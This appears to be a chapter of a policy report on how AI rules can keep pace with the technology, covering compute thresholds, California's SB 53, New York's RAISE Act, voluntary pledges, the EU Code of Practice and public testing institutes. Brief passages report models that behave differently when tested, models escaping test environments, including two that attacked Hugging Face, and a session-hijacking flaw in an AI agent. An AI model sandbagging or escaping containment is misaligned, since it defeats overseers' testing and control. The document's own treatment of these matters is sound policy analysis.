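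### Changes without a new law

The Commission can change part of an EU law by delegated act, which it adopts after consulting national experts. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to block the act, and either can extend this by another three. Even with a year of preparation, this would take less than half as long as the 39 months the AI Act needed to become law. Member states sometimes use their veto. In 2019 they unanimously rejected the Commission's list of 23 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, that it considered to be doing too little against money laundering. A more common risk may be that the Commission does not use its power to adopt delegated acts.

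American agencies can make uncontroversial changes through a direct final rule. The agency publishes the rule without first proposing it, and the rule takes effect on a set date unless somebody objects. The EPA has used this procedure since the 1980s to approve small changes to states' air pollution plans. An agency could use it to replace a reference to an old AI testing standard with the new edition.

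The procedure depends on agencies being honest about which changes are minor. In May 2025 the Department of Energy tried to use it to repeal a package of rules, including accessibility requirements for new buildings. It received thousands of objections and postponed the changes. The right to object protects the public, but it also lets a single opponent send a trivial correction back to the slow procedure.

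### The compute threshold

A numerical threshold spares lawmakers from deciding about each new product. The EU AI Act's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* presumes that a model belongs to the most powerful class if its maker used more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) to train it. Makers of models above the threshold must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

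A company can work out whether it will cross the line. Suppose it trains a model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Lawmakers chose computation in large part because it is predictable. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that companies plan training and reserve chips in advance, so they should know before a model is finished that it will exceed the threshold. They must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, and can argue that their model is an exception. A test of abilities would come closer to what lawmakers care about, but nobody can run it until the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

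California's expert working group on advanced AI reached a similar view. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group thought training computation might be the "most attractive option" for deciding which models to regulate. It warned against relying on company features such as the number of employees, because a small company can build a powerful model.

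The threshold reflects the models of 2023. GPT-4, then the best known, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and few other models were above the threshold. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass it, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold by delegated act when technical progress makes this necessary, but the Commission decides when that is. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that in July 2025 France and Germany were already asking for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief governments that September. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change. The delegated act had removed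 most of the legal obstacles to a quick decision, but it had not given the Commission a reason to make one.

It isn't clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If the threshold had grown as fast from the political deal in December 2023, it would have reached about 1.1 × 10^26 two years later. But developers also learn to get the same performance from less computation, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed halved about every eight months. To catch every model at least as capable as a 10^25 model from 2023, the threshold would have had to fall eightfold in those two years, to about 1.25 × 10^24.

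The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 90. Raising the number makes sense if the rule is meant for the few leading companies. The Act's wording favours this reading, because it defines the relevant abilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Lowering the number makes sense if a model that was dangerous in 2023 is still dangerous when ten more companies can afford to build it. That danger does not shrink just because time passes, though better defences might reduce it.

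Computation spent after the initial training weakens any such threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from this later computation. Some of it is further training before release, which counts towards the EU's total. But developers also let models use more computation to work through a problem before answering, which does not count.

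Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the model answers immediately. Another trains a model with 0.8 × 10^25 operations but lets it use 100 times as much computation on each answer. The presumption covers only the first model, although the second may be much better at planning a cyberattack. The second model's ability also depends on how much a user will pay for each answer, so no single number fixed at the end of training can describe it.

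The Commission can put a model below the threshold into the top class on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. Officials have to notice the model first, which brings back the recognition delay that the threshold was meant to avoid.

### Rules that wait for a capability

An if-then rule names the dangerous ability directly. For example, a law might require a company to restrict a model to verified customers within 30 days if an outside tester finds that the model can break into an ordinary company's network without human help. Legislators would debate the rule before the ability exists, when no company has a product to defend, and companies could prepare the safeguards in advance.

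So far, companies have written most rules of this kind for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. California's law on advanced models has since made some of these promises enforceable, but each company still chooses which conditions trigger a response and what that response is.

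If-then rules fail when nobody can tell whether the condition has been met. Anthropic and outside observers have already disagreed about whether its AI research has sped up enough to cross the company's own threshold. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model performs worse when it detects a test, a dangerous ability could go undetected and the rule would not be triggered. Relying on capability triggers alone is therefore risky. A compute threshold could determine which models need testing, and the test results could then determine what their makers have to do.

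### California's SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, on 7 January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to *California SB 53*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. Wiener added the main transparency duties only on 9 July, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, so the legislature passed them in under three months.

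That speed depended on earlier work. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Newsom vetoed it that September and then convened the expert working group, whose final report in June 2025 was the basis for SB 53. Counting from the first bill, California took about 20 months.

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines such risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the other duties:

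- Companies must review the framework every year, and publish any important change within 30 days with their reasons.
- They must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.
- They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.
- They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

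SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, and it sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. It does not set a safety level that models must reach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies. That makes SB 53 the first stage of a staged rule, although its text does not include the later stages.

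The law's definitions need regular revision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the 10^26 threshold, although they were far easier to manipulate than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models in American government tests. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that the law could cover many more companies as computing gets cheaper.

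Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must favour definitions that outsiders can check and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it. Its recommendations are advisory, so the legislature must pass any change.

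An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed this power to meet opponents' concerns. The committee's *SB 1047* shows that a version of that bill would have let a state body update the definition itself from 2027. Under SB 53, if the department gives its first advice on 1 January 2027 and the legislature acts on it that year, a new definition would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed the law. If the world's AI computing power continued to grow 3.3-fold a year, it would grow about 15-fold over those 27 months.

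According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the legislature can act faster only with a two-thirds vote for an urgent bill or by a few other special routes.

Events have moved faster than the reviews. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules. Two months later the agencies proposed that the state set safety standards for AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's life, limit the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) links the proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments. By early December these were still recommendations, and SB 53 remained the law in force.

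The first public summary of incidents reported under SB 53 is not due until January 2027, so the proposals for a second stage came before the public evidence that the first stage was supposed to produce. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, helped prepare the recommendations, so those reports may have influenced them. But the immediate cause was a series of public incidents and a governor willing to act, neither of which the law had provided for.

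### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, about three months after its sponsors introduced it. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on 19 December, only after lawmakers agreed to change it. The legislature passed the amendments on 11 March 2026 and she signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies do not have to comply until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

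The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to SB 53. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) explains that the largest developers must publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the changes to the revenue test and the penalties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| First bill to final text | Under 9 months, or about 20 from SB 1047 | About a year |
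| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Means of updating | Yearly advice to the legislature | Rules from a new office, or a new statute |

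Under the revenue test, a young company with a powerful model and few customers would have only the lighter duties, a weakness that California's working group warned about.

New York handles revision differently from California, giving broad rule-making power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office could specify what a framework must contain, or how to report an incident, without waiting for the legislature. But an agency's rule can't normally contradict the statute, so a number written into the Act may be as hard to change as the Delaney Clause was. Researchers will have a useful comparison if both states' laws survive federal efforts to override them. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

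Bailey (2026), in *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is convincing for a first stage, but it gives little guidance on how a state should get to a second one.

### How often planned revision happens

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules, most of them about health, safety or the environment. Only five were programmes in which the government had committed in advance to reconsider a rule and also gathered new evidence for that purpose.

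More than half of the 32 initiatives failed an earlier check of whether they had happened and involved substantial changes. Six of those that failed were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence on how the old ones had worked. The federal car safety agency published studies of its past rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no rule it had changed as a result.

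The search was informal and covered one country, so five out of 32 can't be treated as a success rate. An agency may also have carried out a review that left no record. Even so, presidents of both parties had been ordering agencies to review their old rules since 1978, and almost none of those orders led to a public account of the results.

Agencies have reasons to avoid reviewing existing rules. Staff told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered new rules. A rule that might soon change is also harder to enforce, and an agency that reverses itself can look weak. Blais and Wagner (2008) add in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts* that the pressure on an agency revising a pollution limit comes mostly from the companies that oppose it. They argue that revisions may be as likely to weaken a rule as to strengthen it.

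Sunset clauses force lawmakers to decide whether to renew a law, but don't ensure that they decide carefully. Congress created a temporary tax credit for company research in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. The law professor Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that expiring tax breaks suit legislators and lobbyists, because each renewal gives companies a reason to contribute to campaigns again.

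Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed laws that would close state agencies on set dates unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. In 1990 the political scientist Richard Kearney found that about a third of those states had repealed or suspended the system. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and few important agencies closed.

### Air, aircraft and medicines

The five successes in McCray and colleagues' survey included important rules, such as the EPA's limits on six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress required the EPA to review these limits every five years. The agency has often been late, and began some reviews only after lawsuits, but it has completed reviews for all six. The limit on airborne particles first covered particles of nearly every size. After studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, the EPA changed the limit to cover those under 10 micrometres,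 and later added a limit for those under 2.5.

Controlling particles accounted for about 90% of the estimated benefits of clean air rules, which made up about three quarters of the estimated benefits of all major federal regulation. About two thirds of the estimated total therefore came from a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency had repeatedly revised. The estimates are very uncertain, and the revisions produced only part of that benefit.

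Congress also paid for ten years of research on particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think this is one of the main advantages of planned revision, because researchers and funders have little reason to study a question the government treats as closed. AI regulators could use the same incentive. Since the typical published study tests a model more than a year old, regulators would have to announce review questions about two years ahead and accept preprints and dated test results as evidence.

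Aviation relies on investigations instead of a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to examine civil aircraft accidents and also studies near misses. It was part of the transport department until Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight. Critics had accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the Board's recommendations. The Board can only make recommendations, but by the time of the survey, authorities had adopted more than 80% of the 10,000-plus it had issued across all kinds of transport.

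All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. SB 53 has part of this arrangement. Companies report incidents to the state, but the state's emergency office has no permanent team of investigators to send to the company. The reports may leave out what matters most.

Medicine shows both the promise and the danger of provisional approval. In the conference presentation *Lessons of the Past*, Oye (2016) compared ordinary drug licensing with adaptive licensing. Under the ordinary system, a regulator approves a drug after trials, and doctors then treat large numbers of patients whom nobody studies. Under adaptive licensing, the regulator gives an earlier, conditional approval for the patients with most to gain. It then follows those patients through registries and health records, and changes the label and licence as results arrive.

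The regulator has to be able to enforce the condition. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration conditionally approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, and required a further trial. In that trial, reported in 2019, the drug did not work. The manufacturer contested the withdrawal of approval, so the FDA did not complete it until April 2023. A conditional licence for an AI model would have to be quicker to end, because the developer might release several successors during a dispute that long.

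### What revisable rules cost

A company that plans five years ahead has to guess what a revisable rule will require. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation, and so less stable than people like to think. National authorities must report what they learn from their sandboxes and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. McCray and colleagues suspect that many firms would prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that keeps changing.

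Companies face less uncertainty if they know when a rule might change and which parts of it might. A yearly review of one number gives them a date to plan around, unlike the EU's Digital Omnibus.

Each revision is also a new chance to lobby. Before SB 53 passed, it lost its requirement for independent audits, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry. Companies with permanent lobbyists can attend every review, while the public tends to pay attention once. But scheduled reviews also help the side that lost. The agencies' November 2026 proposals would bring back compulsory independent checks that go further than the audits legislators dropped a year earlier.

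The most serious objection is that revisable law moves decisions from elected legislators to officials. The EU's treaties allow the Commission to change only the "non-essential" elements of a law by delegated act. The compute threshold is more than a technical detail, because it determines which companies must obey. France and Germany treated it as economic policy when they asked for a higher one to help their own firms. Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act but rarely do, and it is hard to tell whether they approve of the acts or have not read them.

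California's legislators avoided this problem by keeping the decision for themselves, but each change takes them about a year. Alternatively, a legislature could decide whether its threshold should follow the leading models or a fixed level of danger, set upper and lower limits, and let an agency recalculate the number within them every year. If the agency did nothing, the number could change automatically by a formula in the statute, much as the ban on burying waste would take effect automatically if the EPA missed its deadline. Legislators would still have to make the political choice in public, and officials would have less opportunity to delay the updates.

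## Codes of conduct, standards and public testing institutes

Governments often turn to codes, standards and company pledges when a technology is moving quickly, because a legislature does not have to pass them first. Even a rule that officials can update every year needs that initial legislation. Some governments have also set up institutes to test new AI models, so that officials do not have to wait for results to appear in academic journals.

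### What soft law gains and gives up

A government can agree on a set of pledges with a few willing companies in weeks, because nobody has to vote and a company that objects can stay out instead of suing. Voluntary commitments are also easy to revise. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If California's legislature added one new definition to SB 53, it would normally not take effect until the following January.

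Soft law can be changed quickly, but it lacks sanctions, coverage and permanence. No regulator can fine a company simply for breaking a pledge, and rivals that never signed can ignore it. A company can also weaken its policy as quickly as it can strengthen it, sometimes within a few weeks.

Gary Marchant, who helped to popularise the pacing problem, argues in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that journals, insurers and courts can enforce soft law. Top journals publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code, and courts can hold it liable for the damage. He adds that the realistic alternative to soft law is often no rule at all. The United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology 15 years after some people had insisted that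 only hard law could govern it.

Stem cell scientists follow journals' rules because their careers depend on publishing, but an AI company can sell a chatbot without publishing anything. Insurers and courts have more power over companies, though mostly after somebody has been hurt. Marchant concedes that companies are less likely to follow guidelines that reduce their profits, such as a rule against using AI to manipulate customers.

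In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez also report finding 634 AI soft-law programmes that appeared between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the last three years of that period. Governments had created 36%. Only about 30% had a publicly stated way of being enforced or carried out, even counting internal committees. Some of the others may have had unpublished arrangements. The count ends before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show how today's largest AI companies treat their promises.

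### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the 16 companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence to answer them. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

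The average company met 53% of the 30 criteria. OpenAI met 83% and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met 13%. Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate either and mostly got the points anyway.

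Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no perfect score the average cannot exceed 21%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements with the American testing institute.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how. The study also cannot show whether a company acted because of its pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the first group included the companies that had already invested most in safety. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House most strongly, because it created no way to check whether companies kept their pledges. They suggest that companies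 publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they did to fulfil it.

One strength of the companies' pledges was that they remained in place after Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not stay within those limits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

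### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made such a promise before the Seoul summit. Its 2023 policy set levels of ability and listed the safeguards a model would need at each. The company would pause development and release if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished, a problem university researchers share. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation,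 and argued that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

Its other argument was that if one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic had in effect promised to be the firm that waited alone in the earlier example of two rivals.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of ability. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

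The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors also have strong safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports the harsher view that Anthropic broke its word and that such commitments are now worth very little.

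Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company was therefore still willing to pause after dropping the promise, but it decides when the pause ends, and nobody outside the company can extend it.

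### Pledges as drafts of laws

Defenders of soft law argue that it is useful even when companies do not fully comply, because lawmakers often use it as a draft for hard law. After Anthropic published its first policy, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice then built on these frameworks. Companies found the new duties easier to accept because the largest had already written the documents.

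The laws can also carry over the weaknesses of the pledges. SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds. It had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent this. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, which it could also have changed by publishing the change and its reasons.

The federal government may follow a similar path. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.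 If it does, the companies will have helped write their own rules, though officials will also have seen which promises the companies could keep.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives makers of general-purpose models broad duties, such as documenting their models and reducing serious risks, and a later code of practice explains how to meet them.

Drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began in autumn 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text with comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that they went through three drafts and missed the May 2025 deadline. The final version came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties it covers began.

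The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took a little over nine months to write, while the first harmonised standard for the high-risk rules took 41 months from request to legal effect. A small group of experts controlled the Code's text, and national standards bodies did not have to vote on it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, only had to confirm that the Code was adequate.

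The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all makers of general-purpose models, and the transparency chapter includes a form for documenting each model. The safety and security chapter is only for makers of the most advanced models.

Euronews counted 26 early signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 1 August 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 that signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

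Refusing to sign the Code does not free a company from the law. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show this another way, with more paperwork and less certainty. The Code does not give the formal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. Companies can also leave a voluntary code. Twitter left the EU's code on disinformation in May 2023, but the EU's new law on online platforms began to apply to it three months later, and the Commission had opened formal proceedings against it by the end of the year.

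The Commission sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the companies. Officials expected a company either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters by other means, so the voluntary text had become the standard even for companies that had not signed it. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

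The Code's force depends on officials who can check whether companies follow it. The unit that enforces these duties had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

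### Public testing institutes

Britain and the United States each announced a public institute for testing advanced models in November 2023. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain's initial funding was £100 million for the task force that became its institute, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. The British institute has tested more than 30 models.

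These institutes work much faster than journals. In 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They published the o1 results 13 days after that model's release and the Claude results 28 days after Claude's. OpenAI's model solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%.

Companies can also act on a finding before anyone publishes it. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together, they let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A regulator would have needed months to order the same repair, and a journal article would have appeared long after the repair was made.

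The institutes can get access to models that university researchers usually cannot. CAISI may receive versions of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. Testing these versions shows what the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards or stole its weights.

However, access depends on agreements that companies choose to sign. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet done so. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI only in May 2026, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in August 2024.

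In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported. They met the deadline, but the White House decided to show the text only to selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Secrecy may protect details that would help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a model passed a hard test or an easy one.

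According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a company may submit a model up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is nearly half the average time between OpenAI's recent flagship models, so a company in a close race has reason to give testers less time. A test lasting a few weeks can miss abilities that users discover later, and neither institute can stop a release. A proposed clause in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could make some testing compulsory.

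### The International AI Safety Report

Officials also need someone to assess the combined evidence from hundreds of separate studies. The *International AI Safety Report* does this for general-purpose AI, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate science, though with a smaller team. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for the report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

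More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed a later one. Companies and campaign groups also commented. Bengio and colleagues had full control of the content, but they did not recommend policies.

The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between regulating early and waiting for proof an "evidence dilemma". The report cannot resolve it, but it can save lawmakers from each having to start from scratch or rely on the first lobbyist to reach them.

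A yearly report goes out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same week as the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Between the two editions, Bengio's team published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, on new AI abilities and ways to manage risks. Such updates can reach officials within months of a change, and the writers can use preprints and company documents without waiting for journals. But the writers do no tests of their own, so they know little about results that companies keep private.

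The next table compares these sources of evidence with journal articles and with the EU's new powers.

| Source of evidence | When officials can use it | What companies can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | Before release, or within weeks of it | Early access and versions without safeguards |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yearly, with shorter updates | To publish the results it would draw on |
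| EU information requests | After a company replies | Nothing lawfully, if the request is valid |
| Journal article | Typically more than 500 days after the tested model's release, in Gabashvili's data | Paid access to the model, or permission for some kinds of test |

### People who move between companies and government

A public institute can learn quickly by hiring people who have built or studied advanced models, because they bring knowledge that companies never publish. Britain recruited Geoffrey Irving, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and the American institute hired Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Universities lend people too, as when Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, became a research director at the British institute.

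Researchers who join public testing institutes may bring conflicts of interest, because many AI researchers hold shares in their former employers. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired Britain's original task force, agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building the largest models. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. The law also lets agencies, under one scheme, borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies, for up to two years at a time, with one extension. A borrowed professor may still have consulting income or a standing job offer from a company.

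Officials also leave for companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year, though he said he would give the fees to charity. Neither move is evidence of a favour, but a tester who hopes to work for a company one day has a reason not to embarrass it. Longer waiting periods before such moves would reduce that risk, but they would make public jobs less attractive to people companies can pay far more.

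Some companies have started to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with "embedded evaluators" who have access similar to an employee's. They can watch how a company uses its models internally, which public testing before a release mostly misses and the law hardly covers. Their independence is harder to protect, because Anthropic invited them and can end the arrangement. METR's earlier assessment of the company also showed that an evaluator may have to leave out its most informative evidence.

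American bank regulators have long had a similar problem, because examiners stationed inside the largest banks can come to see things as the bankers do. The regulators move lead examiners to another bank every few years, and senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised. Amodei wants a law to make embedded evaluators part of the rules for advanced AI. If the law also let a public body choose and pay the evaluators, companies could no longer pick or dismiss them.
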